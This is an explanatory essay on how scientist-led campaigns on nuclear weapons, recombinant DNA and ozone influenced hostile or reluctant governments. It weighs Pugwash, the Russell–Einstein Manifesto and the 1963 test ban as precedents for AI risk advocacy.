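# Scientist-led international movements as precedents for AI risk advocacy under hostile governments

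## What scientist-led movements are and how their influence is judged

In a scientist-led movement, scientists organise and use their expertise and standing to press for limits on a danger that their field has created or discovered. Physicists did this with nuclear weapons after 1945, molecular biologists with gene splicing in the 1970s, and atmospheric chemists with the gases that destroy the ozone layer. These campaigns have drawn new interest since 2025 from people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. They face a United States government that rejects international control of the technology, and they want to know whether scientists can change an unwilling government's policy. People most often cite three cases as reasons to think they can.

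The oldest of these movements began in 1955, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The manifesto led in 1957 to the first of the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings on nuclear arms between scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Over the next three decades, the two superpowers signed several treaties limiting those arms.

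In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is spliced together from different organisms. Nobody knew whether an altered microbe might spread disease. In 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with graded safety precautions, and the government agency that paid for most of the research turned these into rules.

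Also in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine that destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Scientists pressed governments to restrict CFCs. In 1987 governments agreed to cut them under the Montreal Protocol, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

AI advocates hope to find leverage in these cases, meaning the ability to make a government or company do something it would not otherwise have done, or would have done later or more weakly. Leverage is difficult to judge mostly because it depends on what would have happened without the advocacy. An obscure adviser who persuades one minister to sign an agreement a year earlier has some leverage, even though a scientist can be famous and right about the danger and have none.

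### How expert opinion reaches a government

Pugwash is the standard example of Track 2 diplomacy, unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states who speak for themselves and report back to their governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) distinguishes it from Track 1, ordinary negotiation between governments, and Track 1.5, in which officials attend in a personal capacity alongside outside experts. People at Track 2 meetings can raise ideas that officials could not, and they can keep talking when official talks break down. USIP's practitioners say the talks succeed most when they have some connection to the formal policy process. Talks without that connection may still build friendships among the participants, but they have no way to influence government decisions.

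The second idea, from international relations, is the epistemic community. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, described epistemic communities as networks of recognised experts who give governments an account of a problem and a policy to address it. Members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Members of a profession usually have less in common, since two chemists can share methods but disagree about causes and values.

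In Haas's account, such a network gains influence when officials do not understand a technical problem and so are uncertain where their country's interest lies. They ask experts, whose answers shape what the officials go on to want. Some of these experts then take posts in advisory bodies and international secretariats, where they can keep advising officials.

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collects findings from subsequent research on when experts succeed in persuading decision makers. Experts persuade more readily when the issue is new or complex, when they can reach all the necessary decision makers, and when they enter early enough to set the terms of the debate. It also helps if they are more united than their opponents, if the dispute depends on measurements of a natural system, and if their goals fit existing institutional norms.

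The ozone case meets most of the conditions on that list. Under a hostile government, however, experts lack access and a good fit with existing norms. Haas conceded in 1992 that studies had not addressed how "recalcitrant states" come to accept ideas that run against their conception of their interests. He also wrote that the distribution of power between states strongly limits the influence of any network of experts. The best-known theory of expert influence is therefore weakest on how to influence a hostile government, which is what AI advocates are asking.

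### Three kinds of hostility

Here, a hostile government is one that opposes the restraint scientists ask for or distrusts the scientists who ask for it. This definition covers three different attitudes, and the precedents did not all face the same one.

Critics on both sides of the Cold War questioned the loyalty of the Pugwash scientists. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recall that American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, and that the staff of a Senate subcommittee on internal security published an analysis of the conferences in 1961. Soviet hawks charged that it served Western imperialism. The American suspicion had some basis. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that historians have documented Soviet efforts to steer Western debates on peace and arms control, though their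 effect on policy is far from clear. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred advisers to the US government's arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices. Such suspicion matters because, as Cross points out, experts lose influence over officials once their policy aims appear to come from anything other than their knowledge.

Nuclear scientists had already met a second obstacle, a government's refusal to accept international control. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, reports one explanation, that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American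 nuclear dominance permanent. A government may believe everything the scientists say about the danger and still refuse international control because it distrusts other states. More evidence about the weapon does little to reduce that distrust.

The ozone scientists faced opposition from parts of the Reagan administration that disliked new rules on industry. The British government, which had large producers to protect, resisted strict limits for longer. Few people accused the chemists of disloyalty. The argument was about whether the evidence justified the cost, so new evidence or a cheaper replacement for the gases could change opponents' minds. The United States government was both an obstacle to the scientists and their strongest ally by 1987, when American diplomats were among those pushing hardest for a treaty.

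Asilomar is the least relevant precedent for advocacy under a hostile government. The biologists already had a cooperative government agency. They worried that Congress might regulate too much, and much of what they achieved was keeping the rules under the control of people they trusted. Asilomar is useful for studying whether researchers will restrain themselves and each other, but much less useful for learning how to move a government that refuses to act, which is what AI advocates face in Washington.

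### How historians infer influence

Historians cannot observe influence directly, so when they find a scientist's memorandum and a later decision, they have to argue that the two are connected. Haas wrote that to do this soundly, researchers need to establish who belonged to the group and what they believed, trace what they did, show their effect on decision makers at particular moments, identify the credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and test other explanations. He also called for comparisons between countries where the experts were active and countries where they were not, and between the years before and after they became involved. Two decades later, Cross found that most of the research still examined single cases.

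Judging a movement's influence first requires deciding what counts as influence. Kraft and colleagues adopt a distinction between direct influence on a state's policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make policy. Indirect influence is easier to claim and very hard to disprove. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may also have had direct influence.

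Government archives offer the best evidence of influence when historians can get access to them, but many records on nuclear weapons remain classified, and informal channels left fewer records. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gained access in Moscow to the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He considers one report from September 1972 particularly valuable. In it, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, tried to justify continued government support. Because he had good reason to present the group's results favorably, the report is better evidence of what he thought would impress his superiors than of what had actually influenced them.

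Memoirs and interviews have a similar weakness. The historian Lodovica Clavarino, writing in the same forum, notes that Joseph Rotblat, one of Pugwash's founders, wrote many of the works about it. Politicians' tributes are even more favorable. Kraft and colleagues cite acknowledgements from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev as signs that Pugwash mattered, but retired statesmen risk nothing by giving such praise.

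The evidence for the ozone case is stronger. For *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas conducted more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990, while memories were fresh, and used files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. He concluded that the experts affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. In his account, their most important effect was on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because what those two did changed the circumstances in which other governments and firms had to decide.

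That is a strong claim with good sources behind it, but Haas counted "concerned policymakers" as members of the community, along with the atmospheric scientists. If the officials who pressed for a treaty were part of the group, then some of the group's influence on the government came from the government's own staff. The case is therefore less encouraging than the summary suggests for scientists with no allies inside an administration.

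Timing helps in judging a movement's influence, but it can easily mislead. In 1985 British researchers reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. We can't tell from the dates how much of the credit belongs to the discovery and how much to the people who had spent eleven years explaining what such a discovery would mean.

Arguments about a movement's influence usually depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the scientists. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is an example. During the 1960s, American scientists at Pugwash and related meetings urged their Soviet colleagues to oppose defences against nuclear missiles. They argued that if one side built such defences, the other would build more warheads to get through them. Some of the Soviet scientists came to agree, including several with connections to the leadership,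 and in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit the defences severely. From this sequence of events, it looks as though the scientists influenced the treaty.

But Soviet leaders may by then have concluded that the defences would never work. If so, they gave up almost nothing, gained an agreement they wanted for the sake of better relations with Washington, and would have signed without hearing from any scientist. They might have repeated the scientists' reasoning in the talks simply because their American counterparts argued in those terms. The surviving record does not show how much faith they still had in the technology. Another possibility is that the leaders were already inclined to agree, and the scientists made agreement somewhat more likely or its terms somewhat tighter.

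Evidence of this quality leaves room for different verdicts on Pugwash. A literature review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found "a strong claim" that the conferences had influenced national and international politics, and reported that historians tie them especially to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* emphasises the 1972 treaty and the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the organisation, write of its "modest impact on world politics". The verdicts differ partly because the standards do. Cross argues that even a small influence on a highly controversial policy change is significant, and by that standard a modest impact on nuclear arms would still matter a good deal.

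Some critics of the epistemic community concept would lower estimates of scientists' influence further. David Toke and Ronald Krebs, whose objections Cross summarises, think researchers too readily assume that experts have easy access to decision-makers. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts succeed only as part of a political coalition, and so bargain like everyone else. If they are right, historians who credit the scientists may be crediting only the most visible members of that coalition.

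### The problem of remembered cases

All three precedents entered the AI debate because change followed them. Campaigns followed by no change are seldom remembered, which creates selection bias. Anyone who studies only the successes cannot tell which of their features mattered, because the forgotten failures may also have had eminent signatories and private meetings.

Nuclear history includes some failures for comparison. The physicist Niels Bohr argued for international control to both Churchill and Roosevelt before the first bomb exploded, but neither adopted the idea, even though few scientists have ever had better access to leaders. Leo Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. According to one study in Hatz's review, his success was limited or ambiguous at best.

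A remembered success can still show that something is possible and suggest how to do it, but it does not show how often the same attempt fails. Hatz found that many authors use nuclear history for purposes that do not depend on a close likeness to AI. They borrow its strategic vocabulary, take warnings from its failures, or point out that governments once seriously discussed proposals that would now sound extreme. A claim that an open letter or a private conference would give AI scientists leverage does depend on a likeness, because it assumes that the government they face, and its reasons for refusing, resemble those in the earlier case.

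Comparing governments within a single case partly makes up for the shortage of failed cases. Haas noted that states often react differently to the same expert evidence. The British and American governments had the same published findings on ozone but drew different conclusions from them for several years, so the findings alone cannot explain what either government did.

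## 1945 to 1957: from the atomic scientists' first defeat to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Nuclear scientists first tried as a group to change their government's policy in June 1945, before the first atomic bomb had exploded, but they did so in secret and failed. Seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, wrote a report for Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war. The physicist James Franck chaired their committee, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the drafting.

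*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic science and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. It also argued that a bigger stockpile would not protect American cities from an enemy who struck first. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the report.

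The committee believed that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If international control was hopeless, the committee argued, the United States should put off even a demonstration, because rivals who did not know that the bomb worked would be slower to build their own. The committee also sketched two methods of verification. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for weapons, or they could allow unlimited production and account for every pound mined.

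Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government's own panel of scientific advisers disagreed with the Chicago group. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the panel concluded no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. Officials could therefore follow the scientists whose advice they preferred instead of overruling scientists as a whole. The split was also political. Arthur Compton, who sat on the panel and had sent Franck's report to Stimson with a covering letter, sympathised with the officials' national aims, and an article in the CERN Courier contrasts his political philosophy with that of the Franck group. Because the report was secret, the Chicago group could not take its argument to the public.

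### The scientists' plan and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly, and several groups of them merged into the Federation of American Scientists. They soon had a success at home against the May–Johnson bill, which would have governed atomic research with a heavy emphasis on secrecy. Time reported that many scientists testified against the bill. Congress dropped it and in 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

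International control was harder because it needed Soviet consent. The federation campaigned for it, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, later described the American government's Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 as an important outcome of the scientists' debates. According to Rotblat's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), the report proposed that an international authority develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes and that existing bombs be eliminated once governments had agreed on adequate controls. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did much of the drafting. The Franck Report's central idea had become official American policy in less than a year.

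President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties for violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union responded by proposing to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project when the United States still had a stockpile, while the Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm with no means of checking on anyone else. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan went no further.

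The scientists had given the negotiators a workable design, but their knowledge of physics could not settle which government should take the first risk. A softer version of the plan might also have failed. Stalin had reportedly told the leaders of his nuclear programme that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), and he was not waiting for the United Nations to restore it.

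In Britain, a smaller body, the Atomic Scientists' Association, proposed international control along the same lines. Rotblat recalled that once the British government decided to build its own bomb, the association's vice-presidents who were close to the establishment in effect vetoed any antinuclear statement. Their connections might otherwise have given the group leverage.

### What the Bravo test changed

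On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was equivalent to about 15 million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Spaulding (2025), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, radioactive fallout reached more than 10,000 people in the Marshall Islands. The fallout also contaminated the 23 men aboard a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was well outside the official exclusion zone.

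Bravo was a trigger event because it injured fishermen from a country at peace, far from the explosion. Until then, most people had thought of the bomb as something that destroyed cities in wartime. The test also gave independent scientists fallout to measure. Rotblat analysed it and deduced that a fission explosion had set off fusion, which then caused a second round of fission. This last stage produced huge amounts of radioactive debris, which he said the American authorities were trying to conceal. The Chicago committee had depended on officials to pass its argument upwards, but Rotblat could contradict a government with evidence it did not control. Over the following years, low-level radiation from peacetime tests became a subject of scientific dispute and public protest.

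Predictions of human extinction also troubled the Soviet leadership. In March 1954 the premier, Georgy Malenkov, took the advice of Soviet scientists and said that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. His critics attacked this as too pessimistic about the survival of socialism, and he lost his post early the next year. In January 1955 the French chemist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist and president of the pro-Soviet World Peace Council, gave a similar warning. Roberts's *Science, Peace and Internationalism* reports from Russian archives that Moscow urgently instructed its delegates to make him retract it. He refused, and a Soviet colleague recalled that he was ready to resign over it.

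### How Russell collected eleven names

Joliot-Curie and the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which he led, had been calling for an international conference of scientists since the early 1950s. In 1950 the peace movement he also headed gathered more than half a billion signatures, many of them from the communist bloc, for a ban on nuclear weapons. But its ties to Moscow made it easy for Western governments to dismiss. Eric Burhop, a physicist who worked with Joliot-Curie, remembered that many scientists wanted a conference but nobody could find a sponsor who was eminent and impartial enough.

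Bertrand Russell met both requirements. In the late 1940s he had favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of nuclear energy, so he was hard to portray as a communist. On 23 December 1954, more than six million people heard his BBC radio talk "Man's Peril", in which he suggested that neutral states appoint a commission to study the effects of nuclear war. He soon decided that a declaration by a few famous scientists from both sides of the Cold War would be quicker.

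Accounts differ on who proposed the conference that became Pugwash. Rotblat credited Russell, and mentioned that he and Rabinowitch had already worked out an agenda for a meeting with Soviet scientists. Roberts credits Joliot-Curie, who he says insisted that the declaration call for a conference. Russell's letters support Roberts. On 11 February 1955 Russell told Einstein that a conference would be slow to organise, run into visa problems and produce disagreements, and that "a very small number of very eminent men" could do more. The call for a conference appeared in the draft of 5 April, after Russell had met Burhop. Roberts also thinks Pugwash might never have happened without Joliot-Curie's federation, but this is harder to accept because Rotblat and Rabinowitch were already planning a meeting with Soviet scientists.

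Einstein agreed to sign in a letter dated 11 April and died a week later. Russell heard of the death on a flight to Paris and assumed the project was over, then found the letter waiting at his hotel. The text Einstein had signed was now largely fixed, since nobody could ask him to approve substantial changes. Joliot-Curie kept bargaining until five days before publication. He discussed the draft with a Soviet go-between, who asked Moscow for instructions. Two of Joliot-Curie's qualifications appear as notes to the published text. A third note, by the American geneticist Hermann Muller, specifies that any reduction of arms must be balanced.

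Of the 15 people Russell had suggested to Einstein, only five signed, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. They were Max Born, Leopold Infeld, Joliot-Curie, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa. Muller, Percy Bridgman, Linus Pauling, Rotblat, Russell and Einstein brought the total to eleven, nine of whom already had Nobel Prizes. Those who did not sign included Niels Bohr and Harold Urey, who had both supported international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, and Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission.

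No Soviet scientist signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Russell had invited the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who asked for changes to the text and a meeting of the signatories to agree on them, in a reply that went to the Communist Party leadership for approval. Leopold Infeld, from Poland, was the only signatory from a communist country.

Russell presented the Manifesto on 9 July 1955 at Caxton Hall in London. He had booked a small room because he feared that few journalists would come, but he ended up filling the largest one. Rotblat chaired the event because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions about the bomb.

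That same month, 18 Nobel laureates meeting at Mainau in Germany issued a similar warning, organised by Born and Hahn, which 52 laureates eventually signed. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, attributes its smaller impact to the absence of Einstein's name and of any communist signatories. Comparing the two declarations cannot show which absence mattered more, but it is evidence against the idea that more laureates make a declaration more effective.

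### The argument of the Manifesto

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Pugwash preserves, opens with a request that scientists "assemble in conference" to assess the danger and discuss a resolution addressed to governments.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto based its case for alarm on fallout. It warned that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could spread radioactive dust over an unknown area, and that a war with many such bombs might end the human race. The signatories wrote that no expert called the worst outcome certain, but none could rule it out, and "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They added that they had not found experts' views on the question to depend on politics.

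The Russell–Einstein Manifesto went further than most arms control proposals by calling on humanity to give up war. The signatories argued that a ban on hydrogen bombs would not survive the start of a war, because both sides would rush to build them again for fear of losing to whichever did so first. They still welcomed an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons as a first step, because it would ease tension and reduce the fear of a surprise attack.

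The Russell–Einstein Manifesto asked governments only to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) says the scientists also called for an end to nuclear tests, but the manifesto contains no such demand. It also has no timetable, weapons limits or system of verification, so a government could have accepted it all without dismantling a bomb. This made it easier for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign, but left governments with very little to refuse.

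The signatories wrote as members of the human species partly to avoid appearing to take a side. Russell had told Joliot-Curie that the declaration must not blame either side and that its signatories should represent all shades of opinion. In 1955 a plain demand to ban the bomb would have matched Soviet policy, and a demand to contain communism would have matched American policy, but neither government could easily claim that people warning of the danger to human life were working for the other. The manifesto admitted that most of its signatories were not neutral in feeling, and asked readers to put such loyalties aside: "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest."

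### Cyrus Eaton's money

Within days, Cyrus Eaton offered Russell money to pay for the conference. Eaton was a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate who had turned a house in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born, into a retreat for intellectuals. The organisers set Eaton's offer aside because Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, had offered to host them in New Delhi. They sent invitations for December 1956, but Russell cancelled because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. Open Philanthropy found that appeals to other wealthy people brought in small sums and refusals. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis also made an offer, but like Eaton he wanted to choose the place, and the organisers went to Pugwash.

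The conference met in July 1957. The official list has 22 participants from ten countries, including seven Americans, three Japanese and one Chinese physicist. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* puts the number of Soviet participants at three, while Kraft and Sachse count four. One of the 22 was a Harvard law professor, although people usually call them all scientists. Burhop also attended, but he, Russell and Rotblat agreed to leave his name off the list so that the meeting would look less left-wing.

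The participants broadly agreed about radiation hazards, arms control and the duties of scientists, and voted unanimously to continue, though Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. He attributed the agreement to their training and to many of them already knowing and trusting each other's work. He also called the meeting the first between eminent scientists from East and West on such questions, but a Soviet delegation had attended a conference on nuclear war in London in August 1955.

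Eaton paid for travel, board and lodging, and also financed the next two conferences. The meetings drew partly on his earlier gatherings at the house, where guests talked in private, spoke for themselves and spent their free time together.

Eaton's involvement damaged the scientists' reputation for neutrality. He often mentioned the conferences in public while attacking American foreign policy, and in a television interview in May 1958 he compared the FBI to the Gestapo. He also pressed the organisers to endorse Soviet disarmament proposals. Rabinowitch answered that they could bring scientists from both sides together only if they avoided statements that seemed to favour either side. Conservative commentators treated Eaton's opinions as the scientists' own, and the Ford Foundation turned down a request for money, partly because it considered Pugwash too political.

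In 1960, soon after the announcement that Eaton would receive the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize, the organisers decided to distance the conferences from him. The American members wrote to several newspapers that scientists had started and run the conferences and that Eaton would be only a guest from then on. Their Soviet colleagues thought this excessive, since Eaton was well regarded in Moscow. The move gave the conferences limited protection, as the Senate subcommittee's 1961 study of Pugwash still devoted twelve pages to Eaton.

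The organisers also decided to write a "true history" of the movement. In the version Rotblat published in 1962, Eaton appears as little more than one of several possible funders. Historians who rely on the founders' accounts are therefore using documents written partly to protect Pugwash from its critics.

### What came of the Manifesto

No government changed its policy because of the Manifesto. The nearest thing to an official Soviet response was the leadership's approval of Skobeltsyn's letter. Spaulding writes that the Manifesto's call for new thinking strongly influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms three decades later. He cites no document or testimony, and the shared phrase is weak evidence of influence.

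The Manifesto led to a lasting institution, Pugwash. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* reports national groups in more than 30 countries, and in July 2025 about 150 people met at the Royal Society in London to mark the Manifesto's seventieth anniversary. Any credit for later agreements, such as the 1963 test ban, belongs mainly to the Pugwash meetings, whose organisers did not think public appeals were the way to influence governments. In 1957 Rotblat and Rabinowitch asked British and American scientists what kind of conference they wanted, and only a few favoured large ones that would issue resolutions to the world. That December the new organising committee chose to hold mostly small private meetings, some to help scientists clarify their own thinking and others to take up immediate political problems with the aim of influencing governments.

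## 1957 to 1972: how the Pugwash conferences reached the two superpowers

The committee that settled on private meetings in December 1957 also decided who would attend them. Its five members were Russell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch, the British physicist Cecil Powell and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the Soviet physicist who had not signed the Manifesto. The committee invited people, often on the recommendation of someone it already trusted, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Nobody could join Pugwash or apply to attend a conference. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least once.

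A conference usually lasted three to five days. According to Kraft and Sachse, participants read each other's papers in advance and argued about them around a table, on the understanding that nobody would later reveal who had said what. The organisers kept small rooms free for private talks and filled the evenings with dinners and concerts, partly so that people from opposite sides could talk alone. From 1961, participants split into working groups to discuss problems in more detail.

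Rotblat's claim that the scientists came "representing nobody but ourselves" was only partly true, but it was useful. A scientist who spoke as an individual could explore a proposal without committing a government to it, and the government could disown the conversation if it went badly. The organisers still wanted governments to hear what had been said. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had little standing with officials in London and Washington, so they relied on colleagues who had more. Two of the most important were Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Paul Doty, a biochemist at Harvard. Both had connections to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up in 1957, and around 1960 both belonged to a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) names Henry Kissinger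 and McGeorge Bundy, both later national security advisers, among the seminar's other members.

Soviet officials chose scientists they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. At least in the early years, the leadership hoped to use the meetings to promote its foreign policy. One regular Soviet participant worked for the KGB. But some of the delegates were also senior members of the Soviet elite with direct links to the Kremlin. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". American scientists could criticise their government freely but had to compete for its attention with generals, weapons laboratories and members of Congress. Soviet scientists had much less freedom to speak, but those the leaders respected could reach the few people who made decisions.

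The conferences cost little. In 1963 the American group estimated that it needed $50,000 a year, but in most years it had about half that, according to Karnofsky (2019) in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

### Suspicion in Washington

Under Eisenhower, American participants had some access to the White House but little influence. Wiesner returned from the second conference, in 1958, and told the president's science advisers that a ban on nuclear tests would not endanger the United States. Two years later Rabinowitch tried to win over George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, who replied that he was not at all sure the conferences had any value. The historian Paul Rubinson describes these events in a chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020).

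The US government's attitude changed because a friendlier administration replaced a hostile one, not because the scientists had won the hostile one over. Wiesner attended the Moscow conference of 1960 and told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with the incoming administration on a test ban. In 1961 John F. Kennedy made him presidential science adviser. Wiesner later wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to his work on the ban, because they gave him information he could not have found elsewhere. Kennedy also sent the conferences messages of greeting.

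Some members of Congress remained hostile. Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, led the Internal Security Subcommittee. In June 1960 the subcommittee ordered the chemist Linus Pauling to name the people who had helped him circulate a petition against nuclear tests, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Pauling had presented the petition, signed by 11,021 scientists from 49 countries, to the United Nations in 1958.

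The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's 139-page report *Pugwash conferences* (1961) portrayed the Soviet delegates as captives of dogma who had come to serve Soviet imperialism, and the Americans as well-meaning people who could not compete with them. Rubinson found that its only sources were favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications. The report did the group little harm while Kennedy was president, although conservative senators revived its charges in 1963, accusing Soviet scientists of having lied to Wiesner in Moscow. Meanwhile, some on the European left suspected the American group of taking orders from the US government.

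### The test ban and the problem of small earthquakes

Nine of the first eleven conferences discussed a ban on nuclear tests. The subject suited scientists because governments could not agree to a ban unless they could detect cheating, and detection was partly a physics problem.

Underground tests were harder to detect from abroad than tests in the air. An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, as an earthquake does. A clear recording will usually show which it was, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. But the recording of a small, distant event may be too faint to tell the two apart.

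In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could identify explosions down to about five kilotons. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. Just before the moratorium began, American scientists set off several underground explosions to test how well seismographs could distinguish them from earthquakes. The results were discouraging. McDonnell (2023) reports in *Working with the Adversary* that Eisenhower's science adviser told him in January 1959 that the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than five. A country might therefore be able to pass off an explosion as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb as an earthquake.

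Eisenhower thought he could either ask for far more monitoring stations or leave smaller underground tests out of the treaty. In April 1959 he offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the offer deceptive, but said he would accept a fixed number of inspections on Soviet soil each year. Later that year Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study the new data together, and Moscow agreed. The Soviet scientists had instructions to ignore, dispute or reject any evidence that supported intrusive inspection. The talks failed, and evidently official talks between scientists could be as rigid as talks between diplomats.

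Pugwash had no power over the larger decisions. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, the same month a Pugwash conference met in Stowe, Vermont. Rotblat remembered that the news cast a deep shadow over the meeting.

A year later, at the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet participants jointly proposed a compromise: sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", would be placed inside the countries that signed a treaty. An international body would examine the recordings. Instruments close to a suspicious event would record it more clearly than distant ones, so fewer events would remain unexplained and need an inspection. The stations would also run without foreign staff, which would leave less opportunity for spying, the main Soviet objection to the manned posts that the Americans wanted.

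The idea of automatic stations reached the top of the Soviet government within three months. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept three of them on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten inspections, and early in 1963 they lowered this to seven. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already indicated that two to four would be enough. The Americans denied this, and neither side made further concessions.

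Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, attributes the deadlock over a seemingly small gap, between three inspections and seven, to a Soviet leadership that was "paranoid" about letting Americans in. Leaders who thought of inspectors as spies saw a risk in every extra visit. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators assumed that the Soviets would cheat. Better instruments could reduce the number of doubtful earthquakes, but seismology could not determine how much spying or cheating either government should be willing to risk.

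The two governments reached agreement by leaving out underground tests and inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed with Britain in August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could monitor the others from outside their borders. The black boxes, Pugwash's best-known contribution to the negotiations, were designed to detect underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. They are good evidence that a proposal from a Pugwash conference could reach Khrushchev quickly, but they did not produce the treaty.

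The seismologists waited much longer for a government to let them in. In May 1986 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, invited an American environmental group to check that the Soviet Union was observing a new moratorium on nuclear testing. American academics set up their instruments about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. A comprehensive test ban did not open for signature until 1996.

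### Fallout and the public

The treaty ended the tests that the public feared most. By the end of 1962, nuclear explosions had released the equivalent of more than 500 million tons of TNT, much of it in the open air. The Bravo test had started a worldwide movement against fallout. People worried especially about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that researchers in St Louis looked for in a survey of baby teeth. Von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, thinks this movement brought about the treaty, which he calls an environmental agreement rather than an arms control one. The terms support his view, because the treaty removed the main source of fallout but left the superpowers free to develop new weapons through underground tests.

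Public pressure explains the timing less well. People were already alarmed in 1959, when Khrushchev turned down an atmospheric ban, and in 1961, when he ended the moratorium. By the summer of 1963 he was more willing to accept a limited treaty. The Cuban missile crisis is an obvious candidate for the cause, since it had brought him and Kennedy close to nuclear war in October 1962. The American magazine editor Norman Cousins was another unofficial channel, carrying messages between the two leaders from October 1962 until August 1963. Historians who see private diplomacy behind the treaty therefore have to divide the credit between Cousins and the scientists.

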